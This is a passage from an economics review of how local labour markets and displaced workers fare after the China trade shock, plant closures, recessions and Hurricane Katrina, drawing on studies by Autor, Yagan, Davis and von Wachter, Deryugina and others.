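Moves between industries do not appear in the table, because a worker who leaves a factory for a local hospital does not change the number of jobs in the zone. These moves were rare, accounting for 0.2 points, which is 14 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment and 6 percent of the growth in other jobs. More than half of the manufacturing decline came from young people who did not take up factory work. Exits from manufacturing into joblessness mattered at first, but by 2019 their contribution was close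 to zero.

The places therefore adjusted largely by replacing one generation of workers with another. Essentially all of the net gain in jobs went to three groups: native-born Hispanic workers without a degree, native-born Hispanic graduates, and foreign-born graduates who were neither white, Black nor Hispanic, most of them Asian. Women gained 1.5 of the 2.1 points. The number of employed white and Black workers was still depressed in 2019. Black workers without a degree bore almost as large a share of the losses as white workers without a degree, although Black workers held only 9 percent of manufacturing jobs in 2000, compared with 69 percent for white workers.

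More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the others were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Over 80 percent of the lost factory jobs had paid enough to put a worker in the top two-thirds of earners nationally. Jobs paying in the bottom third made up 62 percent of the net gain, and jobs paying in the top third only 6 percent. Graduates gained well-paid jobs, but workers without a degree lost about as many.

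Autor and colleagues suggest that places could add hospital and restaurant jobs after losing the factories that brought in their income because retired factory workers kept money flowing in. Social Security (the federal pension) and Medicare (federal health insurance for older people) pay for care that people nearby have to provide, and the nurses and doctors who move in for this work have children who need teachers. These services also employ more people per dollar than manufacturing does, so the number of jobs can grow while average income falls. Autor and colleagues have not tested this explanation, but it fits their estimates that the numbers of children and of people over 65 both grew in exposed zones. It also fits the 2021 finding that the extra government payments to these areas were mainly Social Security and Medicare.

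### The factory workers of 2000

The original factory workers did not share much in this recovery. Autor and colleagues compared people who had manufacturing jobs in highly exposed zones in 2000 with manufacturing workers elsewhere. By 2010 the exposed workers' employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but the exposed workers were then 1.2 points less likely to be working in manufacturing in their original zone and 1.6 points less likely to have a job in another zone. They were 2.5 points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing.

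That last figure is consistent with the finding that few workers changed industries, because it is a share of factory workers, who made up only about a tenth of working-age adults. As a share of the whole adult population, it is roughly a quarter of a percentage point, while other industries added 3.5 points. Moves out of factory work therefore explain very little of the growth of services, though they mattered a good deal to the workers who made them.

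Earnings recovered less than employment did. Workers who started in the bottom third of earners became less likely to have a job at all, mainly because fewer rose into the top third. Those from the middle third became less likely to move up and more likely to fall to the bottom, and even those who stayed in manufacturing missed out on promotion to better pay. Workers from the top third lost ground for a decade and then regained nearly all of it. Barreto and colleagues cite similar, earlier American evidence that higher-paid factory workers more often left manufacturing and lost less income, while lower-paid ones tended to stay and lost more.

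The near-recovery of employment may be overstated, because the comparison drops people once they turn 65. A machinist who lost a job at 52 and never worked again counts towards the gap in 2010 but not in 2019. The 2019 figure covers only workers who were 45 or younger in 2000, who had the most time to start again. The estimates also leave out any losses that factory workers suffered everywhere, because the comparison group worked in manufacturing too, and the industry was shrinking nationally.

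### Fewer arrivals and fewer departures

Workers in highly exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Within two years of the start of the surge, departures had fallen by about half a percent of the initial working-age population, and they stayed low for roughly a decade before picking up. Arrivals fell by more, and were down by 1 percent of the initial population after ten years and 0.6 percent after nineteen. Net migration between zones therefore reduced employment in the exposed areas, as Blanchard and Katz would expect, but the reduction came from the drop in arrivals.

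Autor and colleagues list three possible reasons why fewer people left. Residents may have lacked the money to move or been unwilling to leave family and friends. Benefits and falling living costs may have made it easier to stay, as Notowidigdo argues. Or the places they would have moved to may also have been in trouble, an explanation that Autor and colleagues take from Kirill Borusyak and co-authors. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these reasons, but the fall in arrivals lends some support to the third. If workers avoid areas hit by a shock, a furniture worker whose obvious alternative is another furniture town has less reason to leave.

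The average changes in migration combine opposite changes among different groups. White workers became much less likely to enter or leave exposed zones. Black, Hispanic and other workers became more likely to leave, and graduates became more likely both to enter and to leave. Explanations that apply equally to everyone, such as lower living costs, cannot alone account for these differences. The records also miss some moves because they locate people only through their employers. A laid-off worker who moves in with relatives in another state and finds no job there is counted as jobless, not as having left.

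### Whether exposed areas shrank or grew

The effect on total population is the least settled part of this research. The 2013 study found that import competition had little effect on the number of residents. Andrew Greenland, John Lopresti and Peter McHenry objected in 2019 that its method did not account for long-running population trends. Ignoring those trends can hide an effect. Suppose an exposed area had been growing by 10 percent a decade and a comparison area by 5 percent. If the shock cuts the exposed area's growth to 5 percent, a simple comparison of the two growth rates shows no effect, even though the exposed area has fewer people than it would have had without the shock.

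Autor and colleagues responded to the objection in 2021 by controlling for each zone's population growth between 1970 and 1990. They then found signs of a decline among the foreign-born and among people aged 25 to 39, whose number fell by about 3.9 percent in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 25th. The estimates for the native-born as a whole, and for older and younger adults, were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

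This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results, in which the working-age population grew by 5 percent and immigrants took many of the new jobs. When Autor and colleagues controlled for earlier population growth, the increase shrank to about 3 percent. One likely reason for the conflict is that the 2021 analysis compared zones with similar initial shares of immigrants, graduates and non-white workers, among other things, whereas the main 2025 estimates adjust only for broad region and the share of manufacturing jobs. If Hispanic and immigrant families were moving to smaller factory towns for reasons unrelated to trade, the 2025 method would partly attribute their arrival, and the jobs they took, to Chinese imports.

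Autor and colleagues have evidence against this reading. Exposed zones did not have unusually many children in 2000, so a large group of local children reaching working age does not explain the later rise in young workers. The number of 18- to 24-year-olds in these zones dropped for five or six years and then rose steeply, which looks more like a response to events than a steady trend. Still, the estimated rebound in job counts depends on how fast these areas would have grown without the shock, and the two studies imply different growth rates. The fall in the employment ratio is more certain, because both studies find that the ratio fell and stayed low, and a trend that adds residents and jobs in proportion would not change it.

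### Europe, Canada and Brazil

Barreto and colleagues applied the 2025 method to other rich countries and also included competition from Central and Eastern Europe, where several countries joined the European Union between 2004 and 2007. The table shows the effect by 2018 of one standard deviation more exposure, again as a percentage of the initial working-age population.

| | Manufacturing jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
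|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −0.4 | no offsetting gain | still depressed |
| Western Europe (nine countries) | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| United States | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 |

The chapter gives the American manufacturing loss as 1.25 points in its summary and 1.4 in its main text. The higher figure is closer to the original American estimate. American regions lost about one in seven of their initial factory jobs, Western European regions one in ten and Canadian regions one in twenty-three.

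This table cannot be used to rank countries by resilience. Barreto and colleagues measure exposure relative to the spread within each country, so a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure may be a much milder shock in Canada than in the United States. They also divide jobs by the initial population, so the positive totals do not show that employment rates recovered.

Regions in Western Europe and the United States adjusted in much the same way. Workers moving from manufacturing to other industries account for 12 percent of the manufacturing decline in Western Europe and 14 percent in the United States, and workers moving between regions account for 13 and 15 percent. Most of the change came from people entering or leaving work. In the United States, these were mainly older workers retiring and young workers starting out. In Western Europe, adults moving in and out of work also played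 a large part, and many of those who filled the new jobs had come from Central and Eastern Europe after the rules on labour migration eased.

Countries differed more in when the new jobs appeared. New jobs outnumbered lost ones from the start in Germany, from 2013 in the United States and from 2015 in Western Europe as a whole. German firms made the specialised machinery that China's growing factories needed, and much of what Germany bought from China replaced imports from other low-wage countries. Barreto and colleagues cite research showing that trade with China and Eastern Europe created more German manufacturing jobs than it destroyed once exports are counted. In Japan, cheap Chinese parts made firms more productive and led them to hire. The United States had much less export growth to offset its losses. Between 2000 and 2012, its manufacturing imports from China grew about four times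 as much as its manufacturing exports to China, in dollar terms.

Brazil's experience suggests that regions do not necessarily recover from trade shocks. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared Brazilian regions by how strongly the country's opening to foreign goods in the 1990s affected their industries, and found that employment fell persistently in the exposed regions. Autor and colleagues note that these effects were even larger than those of Chinese competition in the United States. Brazil is only a loose guide to American towns because it is poorer and has different labour laws, but its experience makes it harder to explain the American losses as specific to Chinese trade or to the recession that followed.

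### Local losses and the national total

These comparisons between areas measure only relative effects, so they don't show that the United States as a whole lost jobs. Between 2001 and 2019, the number of jobs per working-age adult rose by 0.2 percentage points nationally, even as many exposed zones fell far behind. The earlier estimate that Chinese imports explain a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment and the 2021 estimate of more than half both come from scaling up such comparisons. In a comment on the follow-up study, the economist Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the national decline the shock can explain, but added that this doesn't weaken the evidence of lasting harm to particular communities.

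The argument that the national effect was small depends on gains that happened elsewhere. Using data on individual workplaces, Bloom and co-authors found that about 40 percent of the trade-induced shift from manufacturing to other jobs between 1997 and 2007 happened within firms, for instance when a company closed a plant in one region and expanded its service operations in another. Autor and colleagues, who report this result, infer from their own records that few factory workers moved with the jobs. The national job total could therefore stay steady without much benefit to the people or towns that had lost the plants.

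Exports may also have offset job losses from imports. Robert Feenstra and co-authors concluded that globalisation on balance increased US manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues doubt that this fits with the steep fall in factory jobs over the same years. Their doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because automation or weak demand could have cut more jobs than exports added.

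In 2021, Autor and colleagues tested whether a commuting zone also suffered when large or nearby zones were exposed to Chinese imports, and found only small and imprecise effects. This suggests that shocks to neighbours did not badly distort the local estimates. But the test cannot detect an effect that reached every zone equally, such as lower interest rates or cheaper goods.

Economists think the country gained overall, mainly because goods became cheaper. In models of the whole economy, trade with China gives Americans a small average gain, and Hanson told the Brookings Institution that nothing in the 2021 paper contradicts the idea that free trade raises national output. But the same models predict only about a quarter of the income differences that the researchers observed between areas. Stanford SCCEI reports that 6.3 percent of Americans were left with lower real incomes, even after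 a generous allowance for lower prices.

Area comparisons can show which places fell behind, for how long, and whether jobs, residents or pay made the difference. With linked records, they can also show which people adjusted. But the caution about national losses also applies to the rebound, because the extra 2.1 points of employment in exposed zones are relative to other zones, and the average effect across all zones is zero by construction. A young nurse who took a first job in a former furniture town might otherwise have worked in a city two hours away. In that case, the town's recovery added nothing to national employment, and the displaced furniture workers were no better off unless the nurse's spending created work for them.

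## Workers and areas after plant closures and recessions

A plant closure or mass layoff affects a known group of workers on a known date, so researchers can measure their losses more exactly than losses from import competition. Import competition builds up over years, and many workers leave an exposed industry before they are laid off. Recessions are almost as sudden as plant closures but affect many employers at once.

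### What losing a long-held job costs

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed the quarterly earnings of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986. They published their method as an article in 1993, and later researchers have built on it. Everyone in their sample was born between 1930 and 1959 and had worked for the same employer since at least 1974. Some left that employer between 1980 and 1986, while 14,028 stayed. To screen out workers who had quit or been fired for poor work, the researchers concentrated on firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent from their late-1970s peak, because most people who leave such firms do so for economic reasons.

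They then estimated an equation of this form:

earningsᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is what is permanently different about worker i, γₜ is the general movement of earnings in quarter t, and βXᵢₜ is the effect of age and sex. Dᵏᵢₜ is 1 if the worker lost the job k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, with negative k for quarters before the loss. δₖ is the earnings loss k quarters after the layoff. Suppose a displaced worker's quarterly pay falls from $6,000 to $4,700 while the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs rises from $6,000 to $6,200. The loss is $1,500, because the displaced worker would probably have had the $200 rise too.

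Six years after a mass layoff, the Pennsylvania workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their old pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Workers who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

Workers' earnings started to fall three years before the layoffs and were about $1,000 a quarter below the expected level just before the job ended. Surveys that compare a worker's new pay with the pay in the lost job, such as the one by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, therefore understate the loss. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that their own estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if they had had only one year of pre-layoff earnings data.

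Displaced factory workers who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less than expected. Those who found another factory job earned 18 to 20 percent less, whether or not it was in the same narrow industry, so some of their old pay must have depended on the particular employer rather than on their trade. After five years, displaced workers were $1,500 a quarter behind workers elsewhere but $1,200 behind colleagues who had kept their jobs, which means those colleagues had also fallen about $300 a quarter behind workers elsewhere.

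Weak local economies explain only part of displaced workers' earnings losses. Unemployment in 1982 and 1983 averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost $700 a quarter more in the long run than those displaced around Philadelphia. Yet Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if all of Pennsylvania's economy had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

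Two choices in this design affect the estimate in opposite directions. The sample excludes anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings, which lowers the estimated loss by leaving out people who never worked again. The comparison group includes only workers who kept their jobs through 1986, which raises it. The 25 percent loss is therefore relative to staying employed in the same job, although many of the displaced workers would have left or lost their jobs later anyway. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, found that requiring comparison workers to stay with one employer can double the estimated loss.

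### How the loss varies with the business cycle and the country

Workers lose more earnings if they are laid off in a recession. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people. In the first year, men displaced in recessions lost 39 percent of their previous earnings and men displaced in expansions lost 25 percent. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still 15 to 20 percent for men displaced in recessions and about 10 percent for men displaced in expansions.

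Earnings recovered at roughly the same pace in both groups. This suggests that the labour market at the time of the layoff determines how far earnings initially fall, and that a later boom does not make up the difference. The estimated loss in the third year is 18 percent for workers laid off when national unemployment is 5 percent, and 26 percent when it is 9 percent. However, unemployment explains only about a fifth of the variation from year to year, so other conditions in each period also mattered.

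Economic models of unemployment fail to account for most of what displaced workers lose. Davis and von Wachter tested several, including one in which laid-off workers restart in low-paying jobs and climb back up. Even that model produced less than a quarter of the observed loss, and the loss it predicted barely changed between good and bad economic times. A forecast built on such a model would understate these losses, even if it tracked national unemployment well.

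Bertheau and colleagues used the same method to study displaced workers in seven European countries. They matched each displaced worker to a worker of the same sex in the same industry and year, with similar age, earnings, length of service and employer size. The table shows how displaced workers compared with their matches. The wage column covers only people who had jobs.

| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of working after 5 years | Daily wage after 5 years |
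|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

In southern Europe, much of the loss came from people who had no work at all. People who permanently stopped working account for 75 to 80 percent of the employment effect in Italy, Spain and Portugal, and women were more likely than men to stop. The countries with the smallest losses also tend to have the most generous welfare states, but seven countries are too few to show that one causes the other. The Spanish data start in 2007 and mostly cover a deep slump, so some of the gap between Spain and Denmark may reflect timing rather than institutions.

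Researchers disagree about why wages stay low for displaced workers who find new jobs. Bertheau and colleagues estimate that moving to employers who pay everyone less explains from 35 percent of the wage loss in Spain to all of it in Portugal. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020), Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Woodbury attribute only 25 percent of the fall in hourly wages to this cause among Americans displaced in the Great Recession. They think wages fell mainly because workers lost specialised skills or a job that suited them unusually well. Training might replace lost skills, but it would do little for someone whose old employer simply paid more than others.

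### What a large layoff does to the surrounding area

After a mass layoff, other local employers may hire some of the people looking for work, or they may shrink because their cluster has lost a leading member. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, measured which effect was stronger after 62 such layoffs in West Germany between 1981 and 2004. Each layoff cut at least 500 jobs at a plant that sold beyond its own area. The plants averaged 8,123 workers and paid 27 percent more than the typical plant nearby. The researchers matched each affected district with one that had a similar mix of industries, ages and skills but no such layoff.

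The layoffs removed 1.9 percent of a district's jobs on average. Four years later, the district had 3.7 percent fewer jobs than its matched district. Employment at other firms was down by 1.4 percent, which made up about 35 percent of the total loss. These firms grew slightly in the year of the layoff and began to shrink a year later. This delay supports the idea that the layoff caused the later losses, because a regional slump would have hit all firms at once.

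The losses fit the theory of lost clusters better than the theory of lost spending. Firms in the plant's own broad industry shrank by 5 percent, and other firms selling beyond the district by 2.4 percent. Employment in local services, which depends on residents' spending, fell by only 1.4 percent, though that still amounts to 0.4 service jobs for each job the plant cut. Broken supply chains were probably not the main problem, because industries that traded heavily with the plant's industry lost no more than others did. However, the industry categories were too broad to identify individual suppliers. Gathmann and colleagues calculate that a 1 percent fall in an area's jobs makes the remaining firms about 0.2 percent less productive.

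Smaller layoffs may affect local employment differently. Vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, report that spillovers soften the effect of German mass layoffs instead of adding to it. Gathmann and colleagues had already compared their results with an earlier version of that work and with a similar study. They attributed the difference to size, because the other two studies included layoffs at much less important firms. If so, a district can absorb workers laid off by an ordinary plant but not by its dominant employer.

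The laid-off workers' employment rate fell by almost 60 percentage points relative to workers in the matched districts and was still almost 40 points lower after four years. Many were over 50, and German employers often offered them severance pay or early retirement. Unemployment among the laid-off workers dropped from 30 percent just after the layoff to about 3 percent four years later, partly because benefits run out after 6 to 32 months. By then 33 percent no longer appeared in the social security records because they had retired, become self-employed or otherwise left covered work. The laid-off workers were only 11 points more likely than the comparison workers to have a job in another district. Leaving the labour force therefore seems to have been more common than leaving the district, although the records do not separate the retired from the self-employed.

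Workers across the district as a whole lost much less. Four years after the layoff, people who had been employed there when it happened were 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job. A 40-point fall among the 1.9 percent whom the plant laid off would alone lower the district average by nearly 0.8 points, so they may account for most of the loss. The district lost jobs permanently, and fewer people moved in. Workers over 50 were 3.4 points less likely to be employed, while those under 50 were hardly affected because they found jobs in other districts.

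### Metropolitan areas after five recessions

A national recession makes it harder to find work elsewhere. Hershbein and Stuart compared US metropolitan areas after each of the five recessions between 1973 and 2009, following them for up to 12 years from the start of each recession. They compared areas within the same part of the country and adjusted for earlier population growth to avoid mistaking Americans' long-term migration to the South and West for recession damage.

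The table shows the result of an extra 10 percent fall in employment during a recession, roughly the gap between the hardest-hit and least-hit tenths of areas in 2007–09.

| Outcome 7–9 years after the recession's low point | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Employment | −11% |
| Working-age population | −5.8% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | −5.6% (3.4 percentage points) |

Pay also fell, most for people with low and middle earnings. Among people still working, lower hourly wages accounted for about three quarters of the drop in annual earnings, and shorter hours for the rest. Young people in particular stopped moving in. Hershbein told the AEA that the population of these places therefore ages and there are fewer opportunities to start businesses.

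These areas were not simply in permanent decline. Many were hit hard in some recessions and not in others. Houston did worse than the typical area only in 2001, although Detroit and Chicago did so in all five recessions. Adjusting for the severity of earlier recessions hardly changed the estimates. Employment grew after the low point in both the harder-hit areas and the less severely hit ones.

Blanchard and Katz, who found that employment rates recover fully, disagree with this result because the two pairs of researchers measured persistence differently. Blanchard and Katz estimated how each year's figures depended on those of the preceding years, then ran the equations forward. Small errors in those estimates compound over a decade. If a shock never fades, each year's gap is 100 percent of the last, but an estimate of 90 percent would imply that only 35 percent of the gap remains after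 ten years.

Short records tend to produce this kind of error. The older method compares each year with the area's own average, and in 13 years of data a lasting fall lowers that average, so the later years look closer to normal than they are. Hershbein and Stuart instead measure the gap directly in each year after the recession. They also ran each method on the data used with the other. The older method showed a full recovery even for metropolitan areas, and their own showed lasting losses even for states. The difference therefore seems to come from the method rather than the choice of states or cities.

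Yagan, by contrast, compared states and found that employment rates in harder-hit states caught up eight years after the recessions of the early 1980s and four years after that of 1990–91, and that only the Great Recession left a lasting gap. Hershbein and Stuart agree about the Great Recession, but object that Yagan identified the hard-hit states with Blanchard and Katz's equations and that these states were already on different paths before the earlier recessions. Hershbein and Stuart's estimates are the better guide to those earlier recessions because they cover many more areas and adjust for earlier trends.

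### Following the same people through the Great Recession

Yagan followed individuals instead of areas, using the tax records of about 1.36 million American citizens aged 30 to 49 in 2007. Yagan measured each person's exposure to the recession by the rise in the unemployment rate between 2007 and 2009 in the commuting zone where they lived in January 2007, even if they later moved. The rate rose by 6.0 percentage points in Phoenix, for example, and by 2.7 in San Antonio. Yagan compared people of the same age who had worked in the same narrowly defined industry for similar pay in 2006.

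Each extra percentage point of local unemployment made a person 0.39 percentage points less likely to have worked at all in 2015. By that estimate, someone from Phoenix was about 1.3 points less likely to have any earnings that year than a similar person from San Antonio. This is a strict test because even a single week of paid work counts as employment. Annual earnings were also 3.6 percent lower for each extra point, and low-paid people lost the most.

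By then, local unemployment rates had converged again. The effect remained when Yagan controlled for unemployment in 2015, so most of the additional people without work had apparently stopped looking for it. They were too young for ordinary retirement to explain why. The harder-hit areas had also not been falling behind other areas before 2007.

Workers in the same industry may do different jobs in different cities, so Yagan repeated the comparison with 866,000 employees of 524 retail chains, whose shops need much the same skills everywhere. Among people who had worked for the same chain at similar pay, those in harder-hit areas again had lower employment in 2015. Younger adults may have recovered better. Hershbein and Stuart report that Kevin Rinz found smaller effects when he studied a wider range of ages, mainly because people born between 1981 and 1996 returned to work more quickly.

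Yagan then tested six possible reasons why the effect lasted.

| Possible reason | What it predicts | What Yagan found |
|---|---|---|
| People could no longer move to better areas | Mobile people suffer less | Renters and childless people did no better |
| People lost unusually well-paid jobs and saw little point in taking worse ones | Small effects in retail and among the low-paid | Large effects in retail, and the largest among the low-paid |
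| People lost skills that were useful only to their old employer | Extra layoffs explain the extra joblessness | Most laid-off workers found new jobs, so extra layoffs explain very little |
| People moved onto disability benefits | Many more claims in hard-hit areas | Probably a small part of the effect, but the estimate is imprecise |
| Long spells without work eroded general skills | Years without work come between the layoff and 2015 | Many more people went whole years without work in 2010–14 |
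| Local demand for workers stayed weak | Laid-off workers do worse in harder-hit areas | They did |

The tests do not rule out either of the last two explanations, and they cannot distinguish between them. Nearly all the additional people without work in 2015 had lost a job at some point since 2007, as both explanations would predict. The most informative comparison covers about a million laid-off workers who left shrinking employers in 2008 and 2009. Those in harder-hit areas were less likely to be working in 2015. A layoff alone therefore does not explain the lasting joblessness, because layoffs did more harm where jobs were scarce.

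### Warning time and the breadth of the shock

After both closures and recessions, unemployment can look normal even though many of the people first hit have given up work. Closures and recessions differ in how much warning people get. Pennsylvania workers often had some warning, since temporary layoffs became more common in the two years before they lost their jobs for good, but they still had a 25 percent loss in earnings. German plants showed no decline in the years before a mass layoff, although employers had to offer a plan to limit the harm to workers. Recessions come with little notice. Davis and von Wachter show that new claims for unemployment benefits start to rise shortly before a recession begins, which helps forecasters more than it helps someone deciding whether to retrain. None of these researchers compared workers who had notice with similar workers who had none, so their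 results cannot show how much a warning helps.

The breadth of the shock probably matters more. After a German mass layoff, the damage was concentrated in one industry and one district, and younger workers could escape it by moving. After US recessions, employment in harder-hit areas fell in every sector and fewer people left. Changing industry or moving away therefore helped less, which fits Yagan's finding that mobile people did no better. The comparison is imperfect because the countries differ and because 39 percent of the German layoffs occurred around the 1993 recession. The matched districts went through that recession too, so the German estimates measure the effect of the layoffs beyond that of the recession.

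Davis and von Wachter provide the most closely comparable estimates for good and bad years, because they define a mass layoff the same way in both. They add up each man's lost earnings over 20 years, discounting later losses by 5 percent a year. The total came to 1.4 years of previous pay when national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. Spread evenly over the 20 years, these losses equal about 11 percent and 21 percent of pay each year.

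## What natural disasters show about recovery and leaving

Where a hurricane hits does not depend on the local economy, so if incomes in a county change afterwards while incomes in similar counties do not, earlier decline is unlikely to have caused the change.

Disasters also help researchers estimate the effects of moving. People who leave a struggling town tend to be younger and better educated than those who stay, so if they go on to earn more, moving may not be the reason. A flood that destroys thousands of homes drives out many people who would otherwise have stayed for life. What happens to them is better evidence of the effects of moving, but it is not as good as an experiment, because they still choose where to go and whether to come back.

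### New Orleans residents after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005. The levees failed, water covered 80 percent of New Orleans, and by the following July the city had 53 percent fewer people. *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Katrina on its Victims*, by Deryugina, Kawano and Levitt, uses federal tax records from 1999 to 2013 to follow the people who had lived there, wherever they went. The records include forms that employers file, so the researchers could also track people who filed no tax return. They identified about 85 percent of the city's residents aged 25 to 64.

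No other city closely resembles New Orleans, so the study built a comparison group from ten cities with similar earnings, population growth and shares of Black residents, including Baltimore, Detroit, Memphis and St. Louis. It sampled households from those cities and gave the most weight to those most like New Orleans households in age, family, home ownership and yearly earnings before the storm. The table shows how New Orleans households changed relative to this group.

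| Outcome | 2005–06 | 2007–08 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly labour income per household | −$2,266 | +$813 | +$2,501 |
| Share with no labour income (percentage points) | +2.4 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Share receiving unemployment benefits (percentage points) | +19.2 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Share living in their 2004 city (percentage points) | −21 | −19 | −11 |

The earnings gap had closed by 2007, and by 2013 the New Orleans households were more than $2,300 a year ahead, or about 7 percent of average labour income. The gain averaged $1,066 a year from 2005 to 2013, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The evidence that the households had no lasting loss on average is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they gained.

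This is very different from the lasting losses of displaced workers in Pennsylvania. One likely reason is that a hurricane does not make a worker's trade less valuable. An electrician from New Orleans could find work in Houston, or at home rebuilding the city. When Deryugina and colleagues informally asked about 20 academic economists to guess the outcome for Katrina's victims, virtually all predicted larger and longer losses than the records show. A separate study by Jeffrey Groen and co-authors, which Deryugina and colleagues summarise, covered a wider area of the Gulf Coast and also found long-term earnings gains. It found long-term losses only among workers in health care and tourism, which depend on having residents and visitors nearby.

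The gains varied widely around the average. Homeowners aged 25 to 44 who had above-median incomes, lived in undamaged areas and stayed in the city earned about $7,200 a year more than the comparison group in 2009–13. Otherwise similar people from the worst-damaged areas earned $6,700 less than that, roughly the same as the comparison group. People with below-median incomes gained about $2,100 less than those with higher incomes. Adding the estimates together implies that a lower-income renter of the same age who stayed in the city after living in one of the worst-damaged areas earned about $2,200 a year less than similar people elsewhere. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines separate estimates and was not estimated directly.

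While most residents' earnings recovered, the city's population did not. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Orleans Parish, Louisiana* gives 343,829 residents in 2010, 383,997 in 2020 and 362,154 in July 2025. The last figure is 75 percent of the 484,674 people who lived there in 2000. The wider metropolitan area did somewhat better, with 84 percent of its 2000 population in 2024, according to The Data Center's *Who Lives in New Orleans and Metro Parishes Now?*

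It is uncertain how much of this loss the storm caused. The Census Bureau produced two sets of estimates for the years just before Katrina, one with the city's population shrinking and the other with it growing (Plyer 2025, *Why 2000 Census data is the most reliable measure*). If it was already shrinking, some of those people would have left without the storm. The city's racial and ethnic makeup also changed. By 2024 it had about 121,000 fewer Black residents than in 2000, about 23,000 fewer white residents and about 15,000 more Hispanic residents.

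New Orleans is nearly the opposite of the American areas exposed to Chinese imports, where the number of jobs rebounded but the original factory workers benefited little from the growth.

### Moving, local wages and aid

Deryugina and colleagues divide the households by where they were in the first two years after the storm. About 62 percent stayed in New Orleans or soon came back, 13 percent left and returned later, and 25 percent left and had not returned by 2013. That last share is much larger than the 11-point gap in the table because people in the comparison cities moved away too.

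Moving seems to have helped many of those who never returned. In 2009–13 they earned about $1,700 a year more than similar people who had stayed. Their new counties had higher typical pay and lower living costs, and after adjusting for prices their advantage was about $3,300. New Orleans had been a poor place to find work even before the storm, and the share of its working-age adults in the labour force was 15 percentage points lower than in other large counties.

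But this comparison overstates the benefit of moving, because people who did well elsewhere had less reason to return. Those who left and came back went on to earn about $3,100 a year less than those who had stayed. When Deryugina and colleagues grouped all the leavers together, they found no statistically significant difference between the long-run earnings gains of leavers and stayers. Average earnings also hide how unevenly the people who never returned fared. They were 6.6 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar stayers to have no labour income, and enrolment in disability insurance rose mainly among people who had left.

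Leavers' higher pay directly accounts for only about $420 of the $2,500 average gain. Leavers made up a quarter of households, and the average would have been that much lower if they had gained only as much as similar stayers. The indirect effect of their leaving could be larger, since wages in New Orleans might have risen less if everyone had come back to compete for jobs.

Compared with the other cities, average yearly pay in New Orleans was $5,100 to $8,300 higher in 2006–11 than before the storm, and $2,400 to $2,900 higher in 2012–13. This fits the large gains among people who stayed in undamaged areas. Part of the increase only covered higher living costs. House prices rose nearly 10 percent relative to the comparison cities over the five years after the storm, and rents rose about twice as much. Adjusted for local prices, the average earnings gain in 2013 was about $1,500 and no longer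 statistically significant, although six years of price data for New Orleans are missing.

Aid and insurance do not count as labour income, so they could have raised measured earnings only indirectly, by paying for construction and supporting local businesses. Deryugina and colleagues estimate that the city and its residents received about $50 billion in rebuilding funds, aid and insurance, or roughly $100,000 per person. The wage increase faded after 2011, as one would expect if a rebuilding boom were ending. The researchers doubt that aid explains higher incomes so many years later, but they could not see who received how much. Nobody can separate the effect of the money from the effect of the storm, because no comparable city flooded without receiving help.

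### What forced moves did for health and schooling

Deryugina and Molitor (2020), in *Does When You Die Depend on Where You Live?*, studied elderly and disabled residents of New Orleans. They estimate that Hurricane Katrina raised the share still alive eight years later by 2.07 percentage points, even counting deaths in the storm and its immediate aftermath. Most of the improvement came from people moving to places with lower death rates.

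The main evidence comes from comparing movers with one another. Before the storm, people who went to low-mortality areas were much like those who went to high-mortality areas. Afterward, where the local death rate was one percentage point lower, the movers' own death rate was 0.83 to 1.01 points lower, which is nearly the whole difference between destinations. Movers' death rates were lower in places with healthier habits and higher incomes, but were unrelated to local medical spending.

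The economist Robert Kaestner, in *Did Hurricane Katrina Reduce Mortality?* (2020), objected that differences in age and in who moved might explain the result, and that the study had not directly compared movers with stayers. Deryugina and Molitor replied that they had already tested for most of these problems. Other studies find that hurricanes do lasting harm to older people. *Long-term impacts of hurricanes on mortality among Medicare beneficiaries* reports that after Hurricane Sandy, older people who stayed in flooded areas had a 9 percent higher risk of death over five years than those in unflooded areas. This is compatible with a benefit from moving, because the study covers only people who stayed. The paper also cites a finding that older people with diabetes in counties affected by Katrina had an 8 percent higher risk of death, which is harder to reconcile with a general gain in survival.

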